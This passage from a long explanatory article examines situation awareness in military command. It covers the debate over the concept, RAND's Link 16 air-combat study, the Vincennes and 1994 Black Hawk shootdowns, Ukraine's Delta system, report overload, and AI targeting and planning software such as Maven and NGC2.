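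A database can store the tanks' position, but it does not understand the danger as an officer does. Endsley would keep "awareness" for people and call what the equipment holds data or information. The disagreement is partly about the word, but it also affects what researchers measure. They can question individuals to find mistaken beliefs, or trace messages between people and machines to find information that never arrived. A study of a command post could reasonably do both.

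### The charge that the concept is circular

Accident reports often say that a crew "lost situational awareness". The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that this explanation can become circular. For example, investigators might infer from a crash into a hill that the pilot had lost awareness, then give that loss as the cause of the crash.

In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened the criticism. They called situation awareness a folk model, a commonsense label that passes for an explanation without describing how the failure came about, and they put complacency about automation in the same class. Dekker has since applied the argument to military cases, including one in which the crew of an American fighter dropped a bomb while looking at the wrong village. The stated cause was lost awareness, which Dekker says "explains nothing". He argues that investigators who cite it are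 measuring the gap between what they know now and what the crew knew then, and blaming the crew for it.

The commentary *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015) also raises the objection on philosophical grounds, arguing that models centered on mental structures end up treating mind and situation as two separate systems. It favors treating the mind as a means of adapting to what a situation demands. On this view, researchers who study only what is in an officer's head will miss much of what makes a decision sensible or foolish, because that depends on the ground, the enemy and the tools at hand.

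Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, answered that the criticisms rest on misunderstandings of the model. A state of knowledge is distinct from what follows from it, since a person can understand a situation fully and choose badly, or choose well by luck. Wickens likewise stresses the separation between awareness and action. Supporters of the distributed view answer differently. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) grants that Dekker would be right if awareness were simply a part inside a person that breaks, but argues that systems, not people, lose awareness.

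Endsley's reply works well for experiments. Researchers can freeze a simulation, question the participants, and score their answers before anyone knows how the battle ends. They can then test whether awareness predicts performance, and because that prediction could fail, the concept is not circular. The reply is weaker for accidents, where nobody stopped the action to ask questions. Saying that a crew "lost awareness" adds little unless investigators can establish what information the crew had, what they believed, and why the two differed.

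### Fighter combat with and without Link 16

The most striking quantitative evidence for a shared picture comes from air combat exercises. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the U.S. Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, an encrypted network that carries tracks between aircraft. The pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties (individual aircraft flights), in engagements ranging from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. An AWACS radar aircraft directed the F-15s, the Blue side, while the opposing Red side had only voice radio throughout.

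RAND, a nonprofit research organization, analyzed the results in 2005. Without Link 16, Blue F-15 pilots scored 3.10 simulated kills for every loss by day and 3.62 by night. With it, they scored 8.11 by day and 9.40 by night. For every 100 Red aircraft shot down by day, Blue lost about 32 F-15s without Link 16 and about 12 with it.

RAND compared how quickly voice radio and the Link 16 data link could update pilots on aircraft positions. A voice channel could carry about three track updates every ten seconds, and pilots had to picture each position while listening for the next report. In a fight between four Blue and four Red fighters, with the AWACS as a ninth aircraft, updating every position once would take about 30 seconds. RAND treated any position more than ten seconds old as useless, since a fighter flying at 300 meters per second covers 3 kilometers in that time. Link 16 can carry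 up to 128 track reports per second and displays them on a cockpit screen.

Experienced pilots told RAND that with Link 16 they spent less time working out where everyone was and more time deciding what to do. The wingman, who would usually guard the leader, could attack as well. Pilots could also turn toward an enemy before their own radars had found it, or chase a Red fighter toward Blue aircraft waiting with their radars off.

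To connect these steps, RAND modeled the opening of one four-against-four fight twice, with the Blue aircraft using only voice radio and then with Link 16 added. It scored the Blue force between 0 and 1 on each measure:

| Measure | Voice only | With Link 16 | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information each pilot had | 0.40 | 0.91 | Calculated for the modeled fight |
| Information all pilots shared | 0.15 | 1.00 | Calculated for the modeled fight |
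| Each pilot's awareness | 0.45 | 0.91 | The information score plus an assumption about memory |
| Each pilot's decisions | 0.20 | 1.00 | Whether awareness was good enough for four tactics |
| Success in combat | 0.38 | 1.00 | Kill ratios from the exercises, with the Link 16 result set to 1 |

The kill ratios came from real flights, but RAND did not test the pilots' awareness, such as by pausing a fight to ask where the Red aircraft were. It assumed that pilots absorbed whatever information reached them, and gave a report between one and ten seconds old a 50 percent chance of remaining useful for another ten seconds. These assumptions make awareness equal to information when pilots have Link 16. The decision scores likewise reflect what the information would allow, and RAND had no data on the decisions themselves. It interviewed two pilots formally and discussed its findings with four others.

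The improvement of more than two and a half times is unlikely to be luck, because the exercise was large and the gain was similar by day and night. It may not be due to the network alone, however. The Link 16 pilots also changed their tactics, and RAND said that separating the network's effect from other changes would require further modeling. The pilots' opponents had no data link, so the results provide little evidence about a fight in which both sides have one.

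The Pentagon office that paid for the study also had an interest in its findings, because it was promoting network-centric warfare, the theory that sharing information through networks makes forces much more effective. John Garstka, who monitored the RAND project for that office, had helped write the theory. Because the Air Force had already gathered the kill ratios, the sponsor's interest is a reason for caution mainly about RAND's explanation of them. The most defensible conclusion is that Link 16 helped pilots win these exercises, probably in part because they understood the fight better.

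### A digitized brigade in Iraq

Evidence from ground combat is more mixed. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders had an unusually clear picture of their own forces because many vehicles reported their positions automatically. Garstka told AFCEA that information had improved between tenfold and a hundredfold. The picture of enemy positions was much less clear and was on a different network, which Garstka acknowledged caused some of the commanders' main difficulties. A commander who can see every friendly vehicle but few enemy ones may still be unable to judge what will happen next.

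RAND then looked for the effects of networking in the occupation that followed. *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007) compares three units that served in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. The 101st Airborne Division had only limited digital communications. The other two were brigades built around the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle, and had a full set of the Army's digital networks and command systems. RAND asked whether the Stryker brigades had better information and, if so, whether they did better at stability operations, which include keeping order and fighting insurgents.

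Comparing units in the same region removes some differences in terrain and population, but others remain. The units served at different times, and the insurgency changed between 2003 and 2005. One was a division and two were brigades, so their troop numbers differed. The later units also had Strykers, armored vehicles that could move infantry quickly by road, which would have helped even with paper maps. Success is harder to measure than in air combat, since a quiet month might mean that patrols were working or that insurgents were waiting. Even a large difference in results between these units could not show how much the shared picture contributed.

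The Link 16 exercises avoid most of these problems because the aircraft were the same and the task was simple. RAND's model of them is limited, however, because it gives detection and identification the same score in every case, so pilots in the model correctly identify every aircraft they know about. Two of the U.S. military's worst mistakes happened because well-equipped crews detected an aircraft and then misidentified it.

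### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser had Aegis, a network of radars and computers that was among the most advanced air-defense systems at sea, but the crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter preparing to attack.

The cruiser Vincennes and another American warship were patrolling near the Strait of Hormuz when Iranian gunboats approached a Pakistani merchant ship, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The Vincennes sent a helicopter to watch the gunboats and opened fire after the Iranians turned their guns on it. Flight 655 took off at 9:47 a.m., minutes after the fighting began. For the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds, one team in the cruiser's command center worked frantically against the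 gunboats while the airliner came toward the ship.

The crew had evidence that the aircraft was civilian. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) relates that the aircraft's transponder had been sending the correct civilian code, but that officials believed the signal was military. The aircraft did not answer several radio challenges, which seemed to support the crew's fears. But silence is weak evidence of hostility, because a civilian crew may be listening on the wrong frequency or not realize that a warning is meant for them.

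The first official account gave the same picture of an attack. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an aircraft diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found instead that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at 400 to 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor. *U.S. warship downs Iranian passenger jet* puts the altitude at 12,000 feet but also reports that the aircraft was not descending.

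Awareness failed first at the level of perception. According to Pentagon sources quoted in Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, sailors misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain, Will Rogers III. If someone had frozen the action and asked him whether the aircraft was climbing or diving, he would probably have answered incorrectly, even though the ship's radar data were right. His understanding of the threat followed from what he had heard, because a military aircraft descending toward a warship during a battle could well be attacking.

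Calling this a loss of awareness would not explain why the sailors misread their data. The Navy pointed to combat stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to how the cruisers displayed information on approaching targets. If the displays needed changing, the sailors were not the whole problem. Correct data can be hard to read under fire, even on a display that works in a quiet control room.

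Carlucci and Crowe said that the mistakes were not due to negligence, and no one in the crew faced disciplinary action. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Carlucci directed the regional command to withdraw an administrative censure.

### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

On April 14, 1994, two U.S. F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where a coalition was protecting the Kurdish population, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative agency of Congress, lists the dead as American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives, an American political adviser and the helicopters' crews.

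The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Mi-24 "Hind" helicopters, a Soviet design that Iraq flew, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. An AWACS aircraft was controlling the fighters, and its crew was responsible for monitoring the airspace and directing aircraft in it. The crew had been in radio contact with the Black Hawks and at times had seen friendly symbols for them on their screens, but they did not stop the attack.

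The fighters' identification equipment did not establish that the helicopters were friendly, so the pilots relied on sight. They correctly perceived two helicopters but mistook the type, and everything they concluded afterward depended on that mistake. According to doc.surf's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the Air Force investigation faulted both the pilots, for the misidentification, and the AWACS crew. The F-15 pilots lacked a fact that people in another aircraft could have given them, whereas the Vincennes crew had misread data from their own ship.

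Stanton and Salmon's distributed view fits this case better than an account of two pilots losing awareness, because the force had information that friendly helicopters were in the area but it did not reach the people about to fire. But the distributed view can make responsibility too vague, since the AWACS crew and the pilots each had procedures to follow and could have questioned what they saw. GAO found that the Air Force's accident report focused on command and control problems, including gaps in what individuals knew.

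The disciplinary actions did not settle how to divide the blame. A court-martial acquitted one officer. Another received a letter of reprimand, and nine more received letters of reprimand, admonition or counseling, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998).

A data link like the one in RAND's study might have saved the helicopters by showing them as friendly symbols in the F-15 cockpits. But someone would have had to keep the helicopters' tracks on the network while they flew low among mountains, where radar easily loses aircraft. The F-15 pilots would also have had to notice the symbols and trust them over what they thought they saw through the canopy.

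## Why modern battlefields strain commanders' awareness

The crews of the Vincennes and the AWACS had only a few aircraft to follow at the critical moment, but a headquarters in a large land war may have to follow thousands of objects for months. Besides delay, deception and mistaken reports, the U.S. Army lists missing terrain data and a changing situation as reasons why a common operational picture (COP) is hard to keep accurate. As the situation changes, a report that was right when a patrol sent it may be wrong by the time a staff officer reads it.

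Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose 1st Brigade hears during the river attack that the enemy tanks have left the wood. If its staff wait ten minutes for a second drone to confirm the report, tanks moving at 15 kilometers per hour will be 2.5 kilometers closer. If they don't wait, they may move their anti-tank weapons to meet a column of decoys. The Army generally prefers that staffs send incomplete information early.

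### More objects in more domains

In March 2025, Lieutenant General Leah Lauderback, the Air Force's top intelligence officer, said the main intelligence problem in a possible war with China was scale, meaning the number of objects U.S. forces would have to track. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that five years earlier he would have asked for more data, but analysts now had huge amounts of it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Intelligence Agencies Think They Can Finally Build a Common Picture*, he added that nobody can read every message on a problem, so an "all-source" analyst without a machine's help is really a "some-source analyst".

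Small drones add to commanders' load because both sides want to track each one, and its camera finds more objects to track. Hunder (2026) reported for Reuters in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that Russian and Ukrainian troops launch thousands of these drones at each other every day along a front of about 1,200 kilometers.

The objects also belong to five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A map suits the first three reasonably well. But an enemy imaging satellite may cross the sky above 2nd Brigade in about ten minutes, and the brigade needs to know when it will next pass more than where it is. If an enemy breaks into the computers that order the brigade's fuel, a map can't usefully show the intrusion, though it could stop the attack as surely as a minefield. A commander therefore has to combine a map, a timetable and a report on the network.

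### Six to 13 displays

Commanders often do that combining in their heads. Retired Colonel Jon Rhone, who once led an Air Force test group, said at the same March 2025 event that decision-makers had until recently consulted six to 13 separate displays, each fed by a different information system. Comparing every pair of displays to check that they match on one enemy unit would take 15 comparisons with six displays and 78 with 13. Officers don't have time for that in a battle, so discrepancies can go unnoticed. They also have to remember what one screen showed while searching the next, which uses up the working memory that a COP is supposed to save.

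The displays multiplied because different organizations bought systems for different jobs. James Andreasen, a U.S. Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American group supporting Ukraine, describes the result in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. The Army has one family of software for sharing positions among troops in the field, another for the command post's COP, another for artillery and another for analyzing large amounts of data. Drone crews have their own control stations. When a crew spots a tank, it may read out the coordinates by radio and send the staff a screenshot. Someone then types the target into the command post's system, and someone else may retype it into the artillery system. Each step takes time and can introduce a mistake.

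Intelligence organizations have the same trouble. *Intelligence on the Battlefields of Tomorrow* (Convery, 2024) found that many combatant commands were building their own versions of the common intelligence picture. It also found that authority to impose a single version was split between the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon. Two attempts in the past decade to build a common version had failed by March 2025. Ryckman partly blamed the agencies' habit of thinking about what each could contribute instead of what they needed to build together. A third attempt, under the Defense Intelligence Agency, began in late 2024.

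Secrecy also limits who can see the picture. If a staff puts a target on a classified network, the company commander or drone crew best placed to act on it may have no account on that network, and an ally may not be allowed to see it. The Army tells commanders to expect language differences and some allies without the equipment to share a digital COP. It advises keeping as much information unclassified as possible.

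Buying the same software does not solve the problem either. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, but it will not get access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). German and Ukrainian officers could soon use the same software but see different information.

### Command posts as targets

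Enemies also have reason to attack the people and equipment that produce a COP. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, reports that Russian forces increasingly use drones to search systematically for Ukrainian command posts, radars, jammers and drone pilots. A later RUSI study adds that specialized Russian units, such as the Rubicon Centre, target drone operators and electronic warfare systems. When a drone crew is killed, commanders lose a source of reports as well as a weapon.

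Headquarters can make themselves harder to find by splitting into small groups, moving often and transmitting less, but all three measures reduce their awareness. An officer who used to turn around and question a colleague now has to call another site, and during a move some of the staff are packing equipment or sitting in a truck. Commanders who stay away from the front to avoid detection also depend more on communications, as Sarah Adams, a former CIA targeting officer, points out in Modern War Institute's *No Place to Hide*. But each radio message gives the enemy another signal to locate.

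Jamming attacks the communications themselves. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is listening to, and the effect on the COP depends on which receiver it drowns out:

- If the jammer blocks a drone's video link, the operator stops seeing new objects.
- If it blocks GPS, friendly vehicles may stop reporting their positions. A transmitter that imitates GPS signals can make them report false ones.
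- If it blocks the link between two command posts, one of them may keep looking at the last picture it received.

The last case can be the hardest to notice because a symbol that has stopped updating looks much like one for a stationary unit.

Losing a communications link can harm a force even when jamming isn't the cause. In January 2026, Russian developers began fitting large numbers of drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which extended the drones' reach and exposed Ukrainian supply routes. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, cut off Russian users in Ukraine on February 1. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judged that the cutoff was already reducing Russia's ability to find and hit supplies. Both armies have also turned to drones that trail a fiber-optic cable instead of using radio, which makes jamming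 much less effective.

### Overload as a queue

Even if every report arrives, the staff may not be able to read them all. Suppose a division has eight analysts who check incoming reports and update the map. Each report takes one analyst 90 seconds, so an analyst clears 40 an hour and the team clears 320. If 300 reports arrive each hour, the map stays current. If 400 arrive, the backlog grows by 80 an hour and reaches 480 after six hours. If the analysts read reports in order, a new one then has to wait for them to clear the other 480:

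wait = (400 − 320) × 6 / 320 = 1.5 hours

The map is now 90 minutes behind, even though every report may be accurate and the analysts are working as fast as they did at the start. The enemy tanks could have driven more than 22 kilometers in that time. Each further hour adds 15 minutes to the wait.

A team that can handle the average load can still fall behind. Suppose eight analysts can process 320 reports an hour and normally receive 300. If reports arrive at twice the normal rate during a half-hour attack, the analysts finish the half hour with a backlog of 140. Once the rate returns to normal, they can reduce the backlog by only 20 reports an hour, so they need seven hours to catch up. Moving the command post can also create a backlog. If four of the analysts spend two hours on the road while reports arrive at the normal rate, the backlog reaches 280 and takes the full team 14 hours to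 clear.

Adding a sensor can therefore reduce awareness. For example, the division, which usually receives 300 reports an hour, might add a drone that sends 60 more, 55 about objects already on the map and five about objects nobody else has seen. After six hours, the extra reports would delay every new report by 45 minutes. That delay might be acceptable if one of the five objects is a hidden bridging unit, but not if they are all parked trucks. Hiring more analysts would prevent the delay, as would switching off a sensor that mostly repeats what others see.

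Decoys also take up analysts' limited time, even when they don't fool anyone. For example, an analyst might spend 90 seconds recognizing that a tank is a dummy.

Under pressure, real analysts skim, skip reports and read whatever looks urgent, so the division might see more mistakes and omissions instead of the steadily growing delay in this queue. The calculation still explains why the Army advises staffs to prioritize relevance over volume.

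### What filtering gains and loses

Discarding some reports before an analyst reads them can prevent a backlog, but it can also remove important ones. If a filter removes 100 of the 400 reports that arrive each hour, the backlog never forms. However, if ten of the 400 matter to one of the commander's decisions and the filter wrongly discards one in 20 of those, the division loses an important report about every two hours, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

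Whether a lost report is worse than a late one depends on its subject. A report on moving tanks may be worthless after 90 minutes, so filtering it out does little more harm than delivering it late. A report on a large ammunition dump will probably still be useful the next day, so losing it would do more harm than delaying it.

Staffs can instead keep every report and read the most urgent first, using the commander's critical information requirements as a guide. Low-priority reports may then wait indefinitely. Software can sort reports faster than people, but neither can always tell from a single report that it is important. For example, three sightings of a single truck on a forest road may each look trivial but together reveal a supply route to a hidden gun.

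### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta system brings together reports on this scale. In 2014, volunteers in a group called Aerorozvidka flew small drones over eastern Ukraine to find targets for artillery. Their reports passed through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns could fire. Delta began as a shared digital map to shorten that chain. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) reports that the army largely resisted Delta for years and kept its paper maps. That changed after the full-scale invasion of 2022, when Delta helped combine intelligence, including tips from civilians, into a picture of the Russian columns approaching Kyiv. In August 2025, the defense minister ordered its use at all levels of the armed forces, Janes reported.

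Andreasen describes how an object enters the picture. Drone crews stream video into a part of Delta called Vezha, where software flags probable vehicles. A person reviews the image, classifies the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, and publishes it to a layer of the map. The record contains the location, time, image, source, and the name or handle of whoever reported it. Everyone with access to that layer sees the same record, and an officer who doubts it can message the crew. If another crew finds the vehicle later, its sighting is added to the record's history.

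Other information comes from radio intercepts and satellites. *See more, plan more precisely*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that troops also added more than 1,700 detailed aerial photographs of the terrain in July 2026 alone. These photographs help fill the gaps in terrain data that the U.S. Army worries about.

The amount of information is very large. The figures below come from the ministry, through its own *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, and the news agency РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026):

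| What Delta handles | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New objects on the map | Mid-2026 | Over 8 million a month |
| Video streams | Mid-2026 | Over 75,000 a day |
| Confirmed drone hits | January 2026 | About 105,800 |
| Confirmed drone hits | October 2026 | 257,264 |
| Drone and ground-robot mission results | Start of 2026 | About 196,000 a month |
| Drone and ground-robot mission results | September 2026 | Over 1.8 million |

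Eight million objects a month is about three every second. Checking each one for 90 seconds would keep more than 800 analysts busy for eight hours a day. Delta avoids a single queue because the crews and analysts who see an object enter it themselves, and each user looks at only a small part of the whole. The operator in Andreasen's account had narrowed the video to 30 streams, chosen by unit and location, and would miss a vehicle that appeared only on another stream unless the software or another user flagged it.

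Much of the ninefold rise in mission results probably came from more units using the reporting module, which Delta gained only in early 2026. Drone hits rose about two and a half times over roughly the same period. A hit means that a drone struck its target but did not necessarily destroy it. Specialists check hits against video, but units also earn points for them that they can spend on equipment, so crews have a strong reason to record successes and less reason to report that a marked position is now empty.

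A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that Delta had cut the time artillery needs to fire on a reported enemy position from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Another officer showed them Delta's record of a Russian howitzer, which listed the date it was first sighted and each attack on it. Such records keep units from wasting drones on a wreck. In one case, combining scattered sightings revealed a hidden artillery crew.

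These accounts come from soldiers who use and like the system, and over the same years drones improved and soldiers gained experience. Exercises provide some support, including one in Germany where a Ukrainian platoon-sized group with Delta stopped an American armored brigade, according to Andreasen, who wants the U.S. Army to adopt the system. The Ukrainians also had years of combat experience and pilots, analysts and jamming specialists accustomed to working together, so the result does not show how much Delta contributed. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll nevertheless told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon in one network, and added, "Ours does not."

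Jamming can reduce the information that reaches Delta. A crew that loses its video link cannot update the objects it was watching and may be unable to confirm whether an attack succeeded. *Engines of war* cites a RUSI estimate that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones fail to reach their targets. Jamming, pilot skill and the target's location all affect that figure. Because users reach Delta over the internet, a lost connection could leave a whole command post without new information. Andreasen recommends that any American version keep local copies of the map and that units practice handling old tracks, duplicates, decoys, stolen accounts and broken connections.

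Deception can spread through Delta as quickly as good information. If an analyst mistakes a wooden howitzer for a real one, every authorized user in the area sees the false report at once. The supporting image gives them a chance to catch the mistake, which a bare symbol on a U.S. display would not. The ministry publishes total objects and hits, which are better evidence of how busy the picture is than of how accurate it is. It does not publish how many entries are decoys, duplicates or symbols that should have been removed from the map.

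### Is the battlefield transparent?

Many officers and analysts now describe a "transparent battlefield", on which sensors are so numerous and cheap that forces can no longer move or gather unseen. Adams supports this view by citing retired General David Petraeus, who described a "death zone" reaching about 35 kilometers on either side of parts of the front in Ukraine. Within it, movement has become one of the greatest risks a unit can take. In The Independent's *How to fight in 'hell'* (2025), Jack Watling of RUSI said that pervasive sensors have made surprise difficult.

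The opposing view is that commanders can see the battlefield without understanding it. *The Illusion of Transparency* points out that the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet predicted about a century ago that hidden movement would end, and argues that more data alone has not helped any side in recent wars make better decisions. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, calls "transparent battlefield" an inaccurate term for similar reasons. A study of the war in Ukraine, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, concludes that cheap drones and public data changed combat but did not have the revolutionary effects that the media claimed.

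Ukraine's invasion of the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024 surprised Russia, even though Russia had drones, satellites and troops on the border. *The Illusion of Transparency* holds that Russian sensors could detect the Ukrainian forces but that Russian commanders did not understand their purpose. *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (2024), from the U.S. Army's training command, TRADOC, attributes the surprise to secrecy. General Oleksandr Syrskyi planned the operation with only a few senior officers, probably face to face. The troops learned of it hours beforehand, so until then cameras over their assembly areas could not have recorded the order.

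In *Surprise is Achieved in the Commander's Mind*, bjdunn61 cites a Guardian report on Russian documents, which indicate that units in Kursk had repeatedly warned of a possible incursion since late 2023 and that the authorities did little in response. Ukrainian forces captured the documents and had an interest in embarrassing Moscow, but if they are genuine, some Russian officers had guessed the danger correctly, and the failure was also partly in convincing senior commanders.

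Kursk is weaker evidence about the battlefield of 2026 because Ukraine chose a poorly defended stretch of border and drones have multiplied since then. Near the main front, cheap sensors have probably removed much of the uncertainty about where moving vehicles are. Elsewhere the change is uneven. Ifri, a French research institute, prefers the plural "transparencies" because detection is much harder in some domains than in others.

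A commander who knows exactly where an object is may still not know whether it is real, so uncertainty has not simply moved from location to intent. *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) accepts that hiding no longer protects American soldiers and recommends that the Army train small units to deceive instead. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that the Army is also developing electronic decoys meant to "raise the noise floor", so that enemy sensors pick up many ambiguous signals around a unit instead of one clear target. Another look from a different sensor may help against such methods. It would have helped less at Kursk, where more drones over the border would mainly have added to the warnings that Russian commanders had already ignored.

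## Software that builds the picture and recommends action

The U.S. military is turning to artificial intelligence (AI) to process reports that analysts have no time to read. Most of this software learns patterns from examples, whereas older programs follow rules written in advance. AI software can find objects in images, link records, summarize reports, propose targets and draft plans. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so if the software misidentifies an object in an image and nobody notices, the error can end up in an order.

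### From an image to a plan

Engineers build software that detects tanks by training a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on thousands of images in which people have outlined and labeled vehicles. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's outlines and labels closely match the people's. On a new image, the network draws a box around each likely object and gives it a label and a score between 0 and 1. The staff see only the boxes that score above a chosen cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more tanks but produces more false alarms.

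False alarms can outnumber real finds when the object is rare. Suppose drones take 10,000 pictures along the river and 20 of them show a tank. The software flags 90 percent of the pictures with tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- Correct flags: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alarms: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

An analyst now has 118 pictures to check instead of 10,000. But about 85 percent of the flagged pictures contain no tank, and two pictures that do contain one never reach the analyst.

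The software must then connect each detection to what headquarters already knows. Position helps, as it does with radar tracks, but intelligence reports may identify the same battalion differently. An intercepted message might use its radio call sign, while a prisoner might name its commander. The software can compare names, places and dates to estimate whether the reports are about the same unit. If it misses a connection, an important note may stay in a separate record that the people planning a strike never open.

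Large language models, which produce text after training on huge amounts of writing, can summarize the linked reports so that an officer reads one page about the tanks instead of 60 messages. However, a model may omit the one message that describes the tanks as possible dummies, or add a detail that none of the messages contains. The officer can catch both mistakes by reading the originals, but this uses up some of the time saved.

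Software proposes targets by ranking known objects according to the commander's priorities and the weapons within reach. Someone has to decide how much each factor counts. If nearness to friendly troops counts heavily, the tanks moving toward 1st Brigade will come first, but if the enemy's supplies count more, an ammunition dump may.

To draft a course of action, the military term for one possible plan, a staff decides which unit does what and when. There are 24 ways to assign four units to four tasks, and 40,320 ways to assign eight units to eight. A hurried staff might work through three, while a computer can score them all almost instantly, checking each against stored figures for range, fuel and travel time. If the database wrongly lists the division's helicopters as fueled, every plan that sends them out immediately will fail.

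Speed alone is a poor measure of planning software. If a program drafts ten plans in ten seconds and an officer needs two minutes to check each one, the commander still waits 20 minutes for all ten. A fair test would give people and software the same problem, then ask experts who don't know the source of each plan to judge which ones would work.

### The joint efforts

Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's effort to let any service's sensors share data with any other service's headquarters and weapons. It is an approach to connecting many systems, so a unit can't install it as a single product. Its success depends on whether individual programs can exchange data. The Army has tested its part in a series of exercises called Project Convergence.

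The third attempt at a common intelligence picture has a narrower aim, a shared account of adversary and neutral forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency leads it through an office with members from the agencies that run spy satellites, analyze imagery and intercept communications. By March 2025 the office was also working to bring in the armed services. Greg Ryckman, the agency official who explained why the first two attempts failed, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that better technology could make this one work.

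Ryckman wants to organize intelligence by object. One record for an enemy tank would combine facts from different agencies about its weapons, armor and electronic signature. Doing this by hand for thousands of objects is impractical, so the plan depends on software. Frederick Coleman, a retired Air Force colonel who now works for the military AI company Raft, warned that such pictures are "only as good as the data behind them". Organizing records by object would help most when one agency's records contradict what another agency knows.

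### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources in one program. It suggests targets and helps staff rank them and choose munitions. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarize documents for it. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

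*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior U.S. officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Accounts differ on what Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same process if officers had to turn each suggestion into a target.

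The best available figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Image-recognition software has improved since then, so these figures may understate what the 2026 version can do. They also don't measure Maven's main advantage, the number of images it can search in the time an analyst needs for one.

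Camouflage hinders automatic targeting whatever the weather. In the same article, Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because all of them are camouflaged. An enemy who learns which features the software detects can also change how vehicles look, so a result from one battlefield may not hold on the next.

### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

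The Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to replace its separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. Those divisions are why staff may have to retype one target into several programs. NGC2 has four layers, each of which depends on the ones before it. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, described how the Army has begun to deliver them to one of its corps:

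| Layer | What it does | III Armored Corps |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Carries data between units, for example by satellite | Arriving since September 2026 |
| Infrastructure | Supplies the computers and servers, including some near the front | Arriving since September 2026 |
| Data | Holds information in a form that different programs can share | To follow |
| Applications | Gives soldiers the programs they work with | To follow |

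Suppose 1st Brigade sees the enemy tanks turn. The transport layer carries the report to division, where servers in the infrastructure layer process it. The data layer stores it once, and the applications for artillery, intelligence and supply all draw on that record. If the tanks turn again, only that record needs updating, but any error in it also reaches all three applications.

Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built the data layer's shared software with the Army. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Army announced one-year contracts, worth $93.6 million in total, for nine companies to write applications. Splitting the work lets the Army replace a poor planning program without replacing the radios, as long as every company follows the same rules for exchanging data.

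The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions experimented with NGC2 for more than a year. In July 2026 the Army tested the full system at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a 10-day exercise at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the exercise involved about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies. The participants faced an opposing force, which makes the exercise a better test than a demonstration in which nobody tries to disrupt the network.

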